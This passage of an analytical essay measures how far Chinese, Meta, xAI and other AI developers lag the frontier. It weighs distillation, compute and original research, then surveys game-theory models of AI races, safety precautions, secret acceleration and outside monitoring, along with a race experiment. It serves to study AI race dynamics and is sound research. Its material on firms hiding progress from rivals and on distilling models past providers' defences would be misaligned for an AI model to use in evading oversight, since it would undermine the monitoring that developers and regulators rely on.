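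Followers may also tune their models to well-known tests. DeepSeek's own results suggested that V4 Pro was about two months behind the frontier, but CAISI estimated eight months. V4 Pro scored 97% in one mathematics contest, ahead of Claude Opus 4.6 at 92%. CAISI also used PortBench, an unpublished test of rewriting a program in another programming language, and on that V4 Pro scored 44%, compared with 60% for Opus 4.6 and 78% for GPT-5.5. CAISI chose its tests in advance, so it could not have picked the ones on which DeepSeek did badly.

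Private tests can underrate open-weight models. Testers often run these models through outside hosting companies to keep their questions secret, and a badly configured host can lower the scores. This probably didn't affect CAISI's test of V4 Pro, because CAISI ran the model on cloud chips it had set up itself and reproduced one of DeepSeek's published results. That doesn't mean DeepSeek cheated, because a developer that trains on many tasks resembling a benchmark will improve faster on that benchmark than on unfamiliar work.

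Models that the leaders have not released are harder to account for. If we compare the dates on which developers finished training, the lag becomes:

lag in development = lag in releases + leader's delay before release − follower's delay before release

Cloutier and colleagues consider what follows if Anthropic finished training Mythos in mid-February 2026, 114 days before it released Fable 5. If a follower released its own model 30 days after finishing training, its lag in development would be 84 days longer than its lag in releases. But OpenAI waited even longer, 218 days, to release GPT-4 after training it, so the part of the lead that release dates don't show may have been larger in 2023 than in 2026.

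### Whether followers are getting faster

Cloutier and colleagues make the boldest claim about the trend, that in each new era of language models, open-weight models took half as long as in the era before to match the era's first closed model. They count three eras. In the first, Meta's Llama 3.1 caught up with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo in July 2024, about 17 months after GPT-3.5 Turbo was released. In the second, DeepSeek took 8.5 months to match o1-preview. The third is the era of agents, which are models that carry out long tasks with tools. In that era, Kimi K2.6 matched Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months, and GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.2 after six.

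The pattern rests on only three eras and depends on which models count as landmarks. Cloutier and colleagues report that DeepSeek V3 came within about 1.5 points of GPT-4o in December 2024, about seven months after OpenAI released it. If GPT-4o had been the landmark for the first era, the lags would have been roughly 7, 8.5 and 5 to 6 months, so they would not have halved from one era to the next. Cloutier and colleagues also acknowledge that benchmarks are an imperfect guide. Kimi K3 scored higher than Fable 5 on their own combined measure, but they still preferred Fable 5 for their daily work.

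Other measurements disagree on whether the gap is growing. *How far behind are open models* finds that it was smallest around the release of R1 in January 2025 and then grew on both public and private tests. Epoch's estimate of the average lag rose from three months to four. But UK AISI found that the lag in cyber skills shrank from 6–10 months through most of 2025 to 4–7 months in mid-2026. It warned that it could not predict from its tests whether open-weight models would repeat the large jumps in cyber skill made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

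The middle of UK AISI's range for the lag fell from about eight months to five and a half. One technology executive told NDTV that "soon there won't be a gap at all", because what took ten months now took four, but he was comparing the top of the earlier range with the bottom of the later one. Across all these measurements, the lag has moved up and down since early 2025 without a clear trend.

### Meta, xAI, Microsoft and Mistral

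Few people have measured the lag of followers outside China, but Epoch's scores allow rough estimates for two of them. Meta's Muse Spark scored 155.1 when it came out on 8 April 2026. The frontier had passed that level between 11 December and 5 February, so Meta was two to four months behind. That summer, Meta's best model on the index still scored about the same, and its lag had grown to more than half a year.

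Elon Musk's xAI reached the frontier and then fell months behind. In July 2025 its Grok 4 scored 147.4, level with OpenAI's o3 at 147.3, but GPT-5 passed both four weeks later. A year after Grok 4, xAI's best model scored about 154, which the frontier had reached in December 2025. xAI fell behind even though it had plenty of compute and, by Musk's admission, had distilled OpenAI's models to some extent.

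The best evidence of how far Microsoft trails is its own statement that testers preferred its main reasoning model to Claude Sonnet 4.6. Epoch gives Sonnet 4.6 a score of 152.6, which the frontier passed in November 2025. If Microsoft's model was as capable as Sonnet 4.6, the company was six or seven months behind when it announced the model in June 2026. This estimate is a guess, since people can prefer a model's answers for reasons other than ability.

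The evidence on Mistral, a French company known for open-weight models, is too old to be of much use. Epoch gives Mistral NeMo, a small model released in July 2024 and designed to run cheaply, a score of 118.3, well below the 126.0 of the original GPT-4 from March 2023. Because NeMo was built to be small and cheap, its score is weak evidence of how far behind Mistral's best models were.

Meta and xAI have easier access to advanced chips than their Chinese rivals, yet in the summer of 2026 they were behind Moonshot and Alibaba on Epoch's index. In November, Meta was ahead of every Chinese developer on the Artificial Analysis index, according to Tom's Hardware, although Artificial Analysis had recently changed its tests in a way that slightly hurt Chinese models.

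### Whether any route can offset a tenfold compute gap

Epoch AI asks whether each of the three routes could make up for having a tenth of the leader's compute. It thinks original research cannot, because it expects the richer companies to make discoveries faster. It also doubts that replication helps followers much more than it helps leaders, who copy too.

Epoch AI guesses that distillation lets a follower get near the frontier's general abilities with several times less compute. Part of the evidence is Olmo 3, an open model that beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks after training on a sixth as many tokens. Distillation was only one part of its training, so the sixfold reduction is an upper limit on what distillation contributed. Epoch AI also points to GPT-5-mini, which OpenAI distilled from GPT-5 and which probably has several times fewer parameters. In head-to-head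 comparisons, people preferred GPT-5 only about 56% of the time.

Olmo 3 saved data and GPT-5-mini saved parameters, and it is unclear how either saving converts into compute. Epoch AI admits that its evidence is patchy and that "several times" is a weak guess. If the true figure were four, a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute would perform as though it had two-fifths. Epoch AI concludes that followers probably cannot fully overcome a tenfold compute disadvantage, though it does not rule this out.

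### How much of the catching up comes from distillation

80,000 Hours reports that the United States has about 16 times as much AI computing power as China, and that researchers would expect this alone to leave Chinese models about 13 months behind. The measured lag is about six and a half months. 80,000 Hours also cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that distillation closes roughly half the gap, as much as giving Chinese companies four times as many chips would.

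These figures fit a simple rule in which every doubling of the leader's compute advantage adds the same amount to the lag:

lag in months = 3.25 × log₂(leader's compute ÷ follower's compute)

A sixteenfold advantage in chips is four doublings, which gives a lag of 13 months. If distillation helps the trailing developer as much as quadrupling its chips, the effective advantage falls to fourfold, or two doublings, and the lag falls to six and a half months.

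Distillation may explain less of the catch-up than this rule implies. If the half attributed to it is simply the difference between the lag expected from compute and the measured lag, that half includes everything compute does not explain. Other contributors include efficient methods such as DeepSeek's, copied techniques, and the large share of American compute that goes to serving customers. The result also depends on the expected lag of 13 months. If compute alone would leave China ten months behind, all other factors together would account for only three and a half months.

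Saif Khan, of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft in Washington, gave Hindustan Times a similar estimate. Researchers at the centre put the Chinese lag at three to six months, and Khan thinks it could almost double without distillation. His estimate and the Institute for Progress's are both expert guesses, because nobody has observed how Chinese developers would do without answers from American models to train on.

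Distillation may have become harder in the autumn of 2026. Anthropic says its new defences have cut the amount of data that distillers collect by 90–99%, at a possible cost of 5–7% of its revenue, though it does not claim that they will keep working. If Khan is right, Chinese models trained after that should fall further behind. But this will be hard to test, because the US Commerce Department tightened its rules on renting chips to Chinese companies at about the same time. Zhipu AI has reportedly delayed its releases because it lost access to advanced chips. A longer lag in 2027 could therefore be due to either the new defences or the loss of chips.

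ByteDance's progress might help to separate the effect of Anthropic's defences against distillation from that of a shortage of rented chips. ByteDance refuses to distil, so the defences do not affect it, but a chip shortage would hurt it as it hurts everyone else. If ByteDance gains on Moonshot and Zhipu AI over the next year, that would suggest that those companies had depended heavily on distillation.

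Kimi K3's mix of skills may be another clue that it was trained largely on Claude's answers. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* points out that Anthropic's filters block requests for advanced cyberattacks. A model trained largely on Claude's answers would therefore learn plenty about programming and little about exploiting flaws, and Kimi K3 seems to fit this description. But Moonshot may equally have given cyber skills a low priority, since it published no results for them.

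GLM-5.2 fits the theory poorly. CAISI found it about six months behind overall but only about four on cyber skills, so the gap was smaller in the area where American companies try hardest to block distillation. In *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, Lebovic (2026) had already cited the cyber skills of GLM-5.2's predecessor, GLM-5.1, to dispute a White House claim that distilled models never match the originals.

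### Signs of home-grown progress

*Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) goes further, arguing that distillation is far from the main cause of Chinese progress. It accepts that answers from frontier models are an efficient way to get a model started on reasoning, but strongly disagrees that Chinese progress would stop or slow substantially without them.

The timing of Kimi K3's release supports part of this. The White House accused Moonshot of copying Fable 5, which Anthropic released only 37 days before Kimi K3. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, almost twice as many as DeepSeek V4 Pro. Moonshot could hardly have pre-trained a model of that size in five weeks, so Fable 5's answers could have influenced only the last part of its training. But older Claude models could have contributed earlier, and a small amount of good data late in training can make a large difference.

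Kimi K3 also beat Fable 5 at front-end coding. A student model can surpass its teacher if it learns from several teachers or continues training with reinforcement learning, but a company that succeeds at reinforcement learning has real skill of its own. NDTV describes others who saw Kimi K3 as a sign that Chinese companies no longer simply copy. Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser who now works at OpenAI, called the model genuinely capable.

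China has the researchers to do original work. More than half of the leading AI researchers, judged by papers at NeurIPS, the field's main conference, are of Chinese origin, according to Hindustan Times. Many of them work in America, but 80,000 Hours notes that a growing share of those educated in China stay there. Original research is therefore a plausible cause of the catching up, but this evidence doesn't show how large a part it plays.

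The size of the lag has been measured, though imperfectly, and the sixteenfold compute advantage is an estimate of chips. Every figure for distillation's share of the catching up is a guess, and no one has published a comparable figure for replication or original research. Distillation probably matters a good deal, especially for companies with little compute, but the claim that it explains half the progress is much less certain than the claim that Chinese models are about half a year behind.

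### The view that compute decides

Epoch AI thinks compute is the biggest factor in which companies can compete at the frontier. It suggests that China stayed within a few months of America mainly because the compute gap did not grow much, and that copying helped only somewhat. Epoch AI offers this as a weak guess because it has estimates of the compute used in training runs but too little data on companies' total budgets.

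If computing power determines who catches up, Chinese developers have reason to worry. According to 80,000 Hours, America produces about 50 times as much AI computing power as China. Tom's Hardware reports that one of Nvidia's newest chips, the Rubin R200, is rated at 50 quadrillion operations a second in the low-precision arithmetic used to run models, while Huawei's forthcoming Ascend 950DT is rated at 2 quadrillion. China can add more chips or rent them abroad, but American companies are building data centres with millions of chips each.

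Epoch AI therefore thinks the gap between the countries is unlikely to narrow much before 2028 or 2029. It quotes Tang Jie of Zhipu AI, who said the gap may be "actually widening". Tang said this before his company released GLM-5.2, which CAISI placed about six months behind the frontier, compared with eight months for DeepSeek's model two months earlier. Autumn figures from Epoch and Tom's Hardware suggest the gap may have widened again since, but they measure different things from CAISI's.

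Meta and xAI do not fit this view well. Both have had far more compute than Moonshot, yet both scored lower in the summer of 2026. Compute seems to limit how far a company can go, but some companies with plenty of it do not reach that limit.

A large algorithmic advance can also temporarily change which developers lead. Reasoning models are the best recent example, and their arrival may partly explain why the gap between open and closed models was smallest just afterward. When a method is new, even the leaders have spent little on it, so DeepSeek could match their early results with a modest budget. American companies have since put far more of their compute into reinforcement learning, and having more compute in total gives them an advantage again.

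If this explanation is right, a follower's best chance to catch up comes soon after a breakthrough, whoever makes it. Keeping up afterwards is harder, because richer companies can adopt the same method and run it at a larger scale. To keep up, a follower would need a discovery that rivals could not easily copy, or one that worked as well with little compute as with a lot.

### AI systems that speed up AI research

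Developers increasingly use their own models to write code, run experiments and look for better training methods. Epoch AI calls this a wildcard, because a company with more compute can run more copies of the best model on its own research. In April 2026 Epoch judged the effect "maybe noticeable but not game-changing", and expected that to change within a few years. The capability gap could then widen even if the compute gap stayed the same.

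A gap of this kind might not lengthen the lag. Suppose the leader and a follower both gain one point a month, and the follower is 8 points, or eight months, behind. AI assistance then raises the leader's pace to 1.5 points a month and the follower's to 1.2. A year later the difference has grown to 11.6 points, but the leader passed the follower's new level only 7.7 months earlier. Because the lag has shrunk slightly while the difference in ability has grown by almost half, detecting this effect requires tracking scores as well as months.

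Followers get some of the same help. According to scaling01, Kimi K3 was at the frontier in writing the low-level programs that make chips run efficiently, which lets researchers run more experiments on the same hardware. Because Moonshot planned to release the weights, other companies would be able to use the model for their own research. How much the leaders gain over followers will depend partly on whether the leaders keep their strongest models to themselves.

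## What game theory says about leaders, followers and safety

The best followers are now months behind the frontier rather than years. Economists and political scientists have tried to work out whether such a small gap makes AI more dangerous. They have used game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose.

The prisoner's dilemma discussed earlier took the risk of catastrophe as given, and developers chose only whether to race. In most of the models below, they also choose how much risk to run. Each model is a game whose predictions are equilibria, combinations of choices in which no player could do better by changing only its own choice.

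### A narrow lead in a race for a single prize

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in *AI & Society* in 2016) models several teams racing to build the first truly powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 for no precautions and 1 for complete safety. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, regardless of the precautions the other teams took.

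A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins and its AI works, and 0 after a disaster, whoever caused it. If a rival builds a working AI, the team gets 1 − e, where e measures the enmity between teams and ranges from 0, where a team does not care who wins, to 1, where a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, and each knows the other's capability. The leader is ahead by D and chooses safety level s. To win, the follower has to choose a safety level below s − D. If it only just wins, its payoff is about s − D, the probability that its own AI works. If it accepts defeat, the leader's AI works with probability s, so the follower's payoff is s(1 − e). The follower accepts defeat as long as:

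s(1 − e) ≥ s − D

This simplifies to s ≤ D ÷ e. The leader wants to be as safe as it can without losing, so its safety level is:

s = D ÷ e, up to a maximum of 1

Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula. The table shows what it implies when e is 0.5.

| Lead (D) | Leader's safety level | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 or more | 1 | 0% |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 0 | 0 | 100% |

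With a lead of 0.2, the follower can win only by going below a safety level of 0.2, which would give it a payoff of slightly less than 0.2. Accepting defeat gives it 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, so it does not try to win. If imitation halves the lead, the leader has to halve its safety level to keep the follower from trying. The leader still wins, but the chance that its AI works falls from 40% to 20%, and the chance of disaster rises from 60% to 80%.

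In the derivation, the leader chooses first. If both teams choose at the same time, there are other equilibria, in which the follower takes more risk and forces the leader to do the same. With a lead of 0.2, the leader's safety level could then be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.4. The formula gives the safest of these outcomes.

More teams also make the race more dangerous when capabilities are known, because the top two are likely to be closer in capability. If capabilities are random numbers between 0 and 1 and enmity is 0.5, the average chance of disaster is 42% with two teams and 67% with five.

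These results depend on the assumption that the developer with the highest score wins everything, however small the margin. Under that assumption, a follower can turn a certain loss into a certain win by cutting its precautions slightly, and the leader has to guard against that.

### A hostile follower that is close behind

In *Racing to the Precipice*, the leader's fear of losing causes the danger. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, by Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe, focuses more on a follower that gambles. It models two states, one ahead of the other, that each decide whether to deploy a powerful technology before learning how to limit its risks. The state that deploys it gets most of the benefits, but everyone shares the danger.

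They find that the follower takes the greatest risks when the two states are highly hostile and the follower is not far behind. It is then willing to cut corners on safety for a chance to get ahead. If it catches up by other means, it has less reason to take those risks, and the shared risk falls.

A simple example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. For a state, being behind a hostile rival is worth −10, being level is worth 0 and being ahead is worth 3. Deploying the risky technology has a 10% chance of causing a disaster worth −50. It also has a 60% chance of moving a capable state up one place, from behind to level or from level to ahead, but a 20% chance of doing so for a weak state. If neither happens, nothing changes.

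| Follower's position | Payoff if it holds back | Payoff if it gambles |
|---|---|---|
| Capable, behind a hostile rival | −10 | −8 |
| Capable, level with a hostile rival | 0 | −3.2 |
| Weak, behind a hostile rival | −10 | −12 |
| Capable, behind a less hostile rival (worth −2) | −2 | −5.6 |

Only the capable follower behind a hostile rival gambles. The weak follower is just as unhappy with its position but has too little chance of improving it. The result depends on escaping an inferior position being worth more than gaining a superior one. If being ahead were worth 10, the state would also gamble when level with its rival, and catching up would not make anyone safer.

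Catching up can also increase the danger. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe find that when rivals are only moderately hostile, or the follower is not very capable, the follower uses a risky technology only if it catches up. Their results therefore support helping a follower catch up only in some rivalries, and anyone deciding whether to help would first have to judge how hostile the rivals were.

They also find that safety research can backfire when rivals are not yet using the riskiest technologies. If researchers cut the chance of disaster in the example from 10% to 4%, the weak follower's payoff from gambling rises from −12 to −9.6, which is better than holding back. The follower therefore deploys the technology, and the actual risk rises from zero to 4%.

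Some experimental evidence also supports the idea that followers take safety risks to catch up. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that people playing a race game found unsafe moves more attractive when those moves offered a chance to recover from a disadvantage.

### Racing when everyone expects to lose

Neither of these models explains well why a company would join a race it expects to be harmed by. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that each divide limited resources between speed and safety. Speed improves a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, while safety makes a catastrophe less likely but delays AGI.

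If the same total resources are split among more firms, the firms spend a larger share on speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in catastrophe. Each firm expects to gain from AGI as long as the number of firms stays below a critical level. Above that level, the firms keep racing even though the expected value of achieving AGI is negative.

Dziuda explains why in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*. A catastrophe harms a firm whether or not it joins the race, so it may as well join and hope to win. In another invented example, the winner gets 100 if all goes well, every firm loses 60 in a catastrophe, and each additional firm in the race raises the risk of catastrophe by ten percentage points.

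| Firms in the race | Risk of catastrophe | Each firm's expected payoff | Payoff to a firm that drops out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 68 | 0 |
| 2 | 30% | 17 | −12 |
| 3 | 40% | −4 | −18 |
| 4 | 50% | −17.5 | −24 |

With three firms, the prize arrives 60% of the time, and each firm then has a one-third chance of winning it. Each firm's expected gain is 20 and its expected loss from catastrophe is 24, so all three would be better off if nobody raced. But a firm that drops out gives up its expected gain of 20, and because the risk of catastrophe falls by just ten percentage points, this cuts its expected loss by only 6. The critical number in this example is between two and three.

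Pressure to keep pace with rivals could explain why company leaders warn about AI and still spend billions building it. Bueno de Mesquita suggests that they may support regulation partly because common rules would free them from that pressure. On this view, their warnings could be sincere, and their spending does not show that they expect the race to turn out well.

Giving each firm more resources always makes AGI arrive sooner, but whether it raises or lowers the risk of catastrophe also depends on whether the number of firms is above or below the critical number. With few competitors, more resources can reduce the risk because firms spend part of them on safety. They probably do this to protect the gain they have. A government that restricted chips in a market with few firms could therefore slow the race but make each firm's AI less safe.

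This model depends most on the assumption that firms split one limited budget between safety and speed. If firms could not easily shift money or staff from safety to building better models, adding a competitor would do less harm.

### When firms keep pace with safety work

In the models above, firms have little opportunity to slow down together and watch how the others respond. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change their speed at any moment, between 0 (a pause) and 1 (full speed). Progress in this race can destroy both firms' profits, unlike in the patent races Fudenberg studied in the 1980s.

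Safety knowledge improves at a steady speed, g, which is slower than full speed. At any time, it can make AI safe up to a certain level of capability, called the safety threshold. If the frontier is above the threshold, there is some chance of a disaster that permanently ends both firms' profits. This risk depends only on the leader's capability, so a follower that is catching up does not add to it.

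In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm's profit grows at rate α when it develops at full speed and shrinks at a smaller rate, β, when its rival does. They compare two ways of behaving. In the first, both firms always race. In the second, called pacing, firms at the threshold advance only as fast as safety does. If one firm is behind, it races to catch up while the leader decides whether to wait.

We can work out when each is an equilibrium by asking what a firm at the threshold loses by slowing down. Its own profit grows more slowly by (1 − g)α. If its rival slows down too, it recovers (1 − g)β, because the rival takes less business from it. Suppose the chance of disaster per year, known as the hazard, is the same at every point above the threshold. The results are then:

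- If the hazard is below (1 − g)(α − β), only racing is an equilibrium.
- If it is between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, both are.
- If it is above (1 − g)α, only pacing is.

For example, if safety improves at half of full speed, α is 20% a year and β is 10%, firms race when the hazard is below 5% a year and pace when it is above 10%. Between those limits, each firm does best by doing what it expects the other to do, as in the stag hunt. If safety improves at 80% of full speed, the limits fall to 2% and 4%, so a smaller hazard is enough to make firms slow down.

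Statements by company leaders fit the middle case. In January 2026 an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, whether he would favour a pause if every competitor paused too. He answered "I think so", according to Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* (2026), an earlier paper on the same problem. Dario Amodei agreed but doubted that anyone could enforce a joint pause. These statements are weak evidence, though, because neither man had to act on his answer.

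### Why the leader waits and the follower hurries

The leader is willing to wait while the follower keeps racing because the follower can catch up without making a disaster more likely, and earns more as it does so. The leader gives up its advantage in return for a safe future in which both firms pace.

One of Fudenberg and Koh's examples shows when this is worthwhile. If their unit of time is ten years, the example has the same g, α and β as above, a hazard of 9% a year and a discount rate of 30% a year on future profits. The leader is at the safety threshold and ahead by one year of full-speed progress. If it advances only as fast as safety does, the follower gains half a year on it every year and catches up after two years. The table gives the value of the leader's future profits, in years of its current profit.

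| What happens | Value to the leader |
|---|---|
| Leader waits, then both firms pace | 3.70 |
| Both firms race from the start | 3.45 |
| Leader waits, then both firms race | 3.40 |

Waiting is the leader's best choice if it trusts the follower to pace itself after catching up, and its worst choice if it doesn't. The follower's promises about what it will do once it has caught up therefore have to be credible.

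The follower also has reason to hurry, because the longer it takes to catch up, the longer the leader has to wait. With these numbers, a leader more than about 2.9 years ahead would rather race than wait. A smaller gap makes the leader more willing to hold back, which is the opposite of the result in *Racing to the Precipice*.

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, pacing has to start before the frontier is far above the safety threshold. If safety is too far behind, the leader would have to pause for a long time and remain in danger while it waited, so it keeps racing. They assume that safety improves at the same speed whatever the firms do, so a firm can make itself safer only by slowing down, not by spending more on safety research.

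### Progress that rivals cannot see

Companies have their best models before the public does, so if one breaks an understanding to slow down, its rival may not notice for some time. Fudenberg and Koh add a delay between a model's development and its release, and assume that the rival sees only released models.

A firm that secretly races during the delay gains a head start of (1 − g) × the length of the delay. The follower can respond by racing too, but it never makes up the loss because it cannot go faster than full speed. Pacing is therefore an equilibrium only if the delay is short enough. The table extends the example above, again assuming the hazard is the same at every point above the threshold.

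| Hazard per year | Longest delay at which firms can keep pacing |
|---|---|
| 5% | None |
| 5.5% | 5 months |
| 6% | 10½ months |
| 9% | About 6 years |
| 10% or more | Any delay |

With these invented profits, a delay as long as OpenAI's seven months with GPT-4 would make pacing impossible at a hazard of 5.5% but not at 6%. The exact figures mean little, but the example shows that a few months of secrecy can determine whether pacing is possible when firms have only a weak reason to slow down. Secrecy does not tempt firms that think the danger is great enough.

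Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could benefit from letting an outside evaluator, such as the research organisation METR, track their internal progress. Rivals would then learn of a secret acceleration sooner, making it less profitable. Fudenberg and Koh count only the danger from released models. If an unreleased model can also cause a disaster, secret acceleration is more dangerous than they calculate, but also less attractive to a firm that understands the risk.

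### How much of the hurry comes from the contest

A firm may also hurry for reasons unrelated to beating a rival. It may want its profits sooner, or give little weight to dangers that mostly fall on others. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to measure how much each of these matters.

Gan models three laboratories during a "takeoff", the period between AI that automates software engineering for machine learning and AI that outperforms human scientists in every field. When the laboratories race, the takeoff lasts 18 months and has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe. If a common rule set the research speed that was best for all three together, the takeoff would last 69 months and the chance of catastrophe would be about 4%. The figures for the race come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, not from measurements.

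The calculation compares the benefit of speed with the danger it adds. Saving a month brings a laboratory's profits forward, which is worth 0.25% to it. It also improves the laboratory's chance of winning the commercial prize, which turns out to be worth about 2.5%. But each of the three laboratories counts only a third of the additional danger it creates, because the other two bear the rest. A laboratory therefore accepts three times as much danger as these benefits would justify if it had to count all of it:

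added hazard accepted to save a month = 3 × (0.25% + 2.5%) ≈ 8.3%

| What remains | Added hazard accepted to save a month |
|---|---|
| All three reasons for speed | 8.3% |
| No contest for the prize | 0.75% |
| Each laboratory counts all the danger it adds | About 2.8% |
| Both changes, as under a common rule | 0.25% |

Because the effects multiply, the share of the problem attributed to the contest depends on which change comes first. Gan finds that removing the contest first closes more than 90% of the gap in catastrophe risk between racing and the common rule. Gan's average over the two possible orders is 65%, and it falls to 44% if the risk of racing is 25% instead of 75%.

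The contest's large share partly reflects how Gan estimates it. Gan sets the contest's strength at whatever value makes racing laboratories spend half their compute on research, as the scenario requires. For takeoffs shorter than about 13 months, no value does this. If laboratories race because they underestimate the danger, the calculation still attributes their haste to the contest. The result is good evidence that impatience and shared danger would not make well-informed laboratories race this fast, but rather weak evidence about why laboratories actually race.

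Gan also finds that spending more on safety helps less than slowing down. Requiring every lab to use 25% of its compute for safety, up from 5%, reduces the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 54%, compared with 4% under the common rule. But this comparison depends heavily on how quickly Gan assumes safety research yields results.

### Whether a close race is more dangerous

The models give different results for close races mainly because their assumptions about the prize differ. If the winner takes everything permanently, a follower just behind is a serious threat, and the leader cuts its precautions to stay ahead. If firms keep earning profits and can respond to each other, the leader loses less by waiting when a follower is close.

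*Racing to the Precipice* predicts that two equal teams take no precautions at all. This is its least realistic prediction, and it follows from the rule that the slightest advantage guarantees victory. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024) let luck affect who wins. They call a race more decisive the more a small lead in performance raises the chance of winning, and in their model more decisive races are usually more dangerous.

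We can see why by making a small change to the model of Armstrong and colleagues. Suppose two equal teams each start with a 50% chance of winning, and cutting safety by a small amount, x, raises a team's chance by kx. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e to a team, so the cut gains it kx × se. The cost is x times the 50% chance that it wins and suffers from its own lower safety. In equilibrium these are equal, which gives:

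s = 1 ÷ (2ke), up to a maximum of 1

Two equal teams can be completely safe or extremely dangerous, depending on how much a small advantage matters. With an enmity of 0.5, they are completely safe if cutting safety by 0.1 raises a team's chance of winning by 10 percentage points. Their safety level drops to 0.5 if the same cut adds 20 points, and to 0.2 if it adds 50.

The contest among frontier developers looks far less decisive than the race Armstrong and colleagues described. The top score on Epoch AI's index has often passed from one developer to another, and companies that lose it still have customers. This supports the view that a close race need not be disastrous, at least while no developer can make its lead permanent.

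Stafford, Trager and Dafoe found that hostility can matter more than the size of the gap between leader and follower. Companies competing only for customers may behave differently from governments that see defeat as a threat to their survival. A six-month gap could therefore be safer between Anthropic and OpenAI than between the United States and China.

### Whether it helps to know more about a rival

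Armstrong and colleagues conclude that teams are safest when they know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own. The table gives the chance of disaster with two teams. "Skill" is the upper limit of the range from which their capabilities are drawn, so the higher it is, the more ability matters relative to cutting corners.

| Enmity and skill | Teams know nothing | Each knows its own capability | Both know both |
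|---|---|---|---|
| Enmity 0.5, skill 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Enmity 1, skill 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Enmity 1, skill 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

A team that knows its own capability is low takes more risks to make up for it. When everyone's capability is public, the leader takes risks if the second team is close. Teams that don't know anyone's capability, including their own, have neither reason to take risks. But if a team already knows its own capability, learning its rival's as well makes it safer in the first row of the table and more dangerous in the last.

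Emery-Xu and colleagues find the same two effects: rivals compete less when they learn that they are far apart, and cut safety drastically when they learn that they are close. Public information is safer than private information unless the race is highly decisive. They also cite earlier work showing that a competitor that overestimates its rival may invest too much in capability and too little in safety, a mistake that better information would correct.

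In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, information helps because each firm needs to know what its rival is doing so that it can respond to cheating. Armstrong and colleagues worry about information that shows which company is ahead, such as a benchmark, whereas Fudenberg and Koh want information that exposes cheating, such as an inspector's report that a company has secretly sped up. Someone could therefore reasonably oppose public rankings and support inspections.

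Detecting a rival's behaviour faster does not always help. *Racing to Ruin* models two firms that can each stop racing permanently, and each learns after some delay that the other has stopped. If the delay is very long, both may race for ever, because neither can expect the other to match its restraint in time. A shorter delay makes cooperation possible but also encourages each firm to wait for proof that the other has stopped before stopping itself.

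The effect of faster detection depends on trust, which Fudenberg and Koh define as a firm's belief that its rival is rational and not the kind that will never stop. With little trust, the firms race until disaster. With high trust, two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever. At intermediate levels of trust, somewhat faster detection can make things worse by encouraging each firm to wait for the other to stop first. Much faster detection solves this problem, because a firm that stops can expect its rival to respond almost immediately.

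### What the models leave out about copying

None of the four main models includes a follower that learns more when the leader advances faster. Armstrong and colleagues draw each team's capability at random. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe consider what happens if the follower catches up, but do not distinguish between research and imitation in their conclusions. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues describe firms that rely on their own resources. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, both firms have the same top speed, and a follower learns nothing from the leader.

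This last assumption matters a lot for secret racing, which is worthwhile because the head start is permanent. Suppose a cheating firm gains half a year of progress on its rival every year. After five years it is two and a half years ahead. If the rival closes the gap by copying at a rate of 50% a year, the lead never reaches one year, because as it nears that point, copying removes almost as much of it as cheating adds. Imitation would make cheating less rewarding and pacing easier to sustain.

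Gan considers the extreme case, in which every laboratory publishes its discoveries at once. No laboratory can get ahead, and each bears all the danger its own research creates, because every discovery makes every laboratory's AI more capable and more dangerous. The laboratories therefore slow down to the pace they would choose under a common rule. Real imitation is slower and incomplete, so a leader that expects to keep its discoveries to itself for six months can still gain from being first. In Gan's companion paper, *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), knowledge spreads more gradually from leader to follower, and stops spreading once the follower overtakes.

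In a race with a single prize, copying shortens the lead, and a leader that cannot prevent this has to cut its precautions. Armstrong and colleagues recommend sharing technology as a way to build trust. If sharing cuts the leader's lead from 0.2 to 0.1 but also lowers enmity from 0.5 to 0.25, the leader's safety level stays at 0.4. A follower that distils a rival's model through fraudulent accounts shortens the lead without building trust, and may well increase enmity.

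The models also make opposite assumptions about whether safety work can be copied, though neither paper emphasizes this. In *Racing to the Precipice*, each team has only its own precautions. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* applies one safety threshold to both firms, as though each could use everything the other learned about safety. If followers can copy a leader's capabilities more easily than its safeguards, the second model underestimates the risk once they catch up. A leader could reduce this problem by publishing its safety methods while keeping its capability research secret, which would help followers become safer without helping them catch up.

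## How falling behind affects safety in practice

Game theorists disagree about whether a close follower makes a race more dangerous, partly because they make different assumptions about how competitors respond to each other. In July 2026, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han published a rare direct test of how people respond, *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*.

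### A race between paid volunteers

The volunteers, recruited through the research website Prolific, played in pairs, each as a company developing a technology. In every round, both players chose at the same time between a safe move, which advanced them one step, and an unsafe move, which advanced them 1.5. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20% chance of being the last, so races lasted nine rounds on average and nobody knew when theirs would end.

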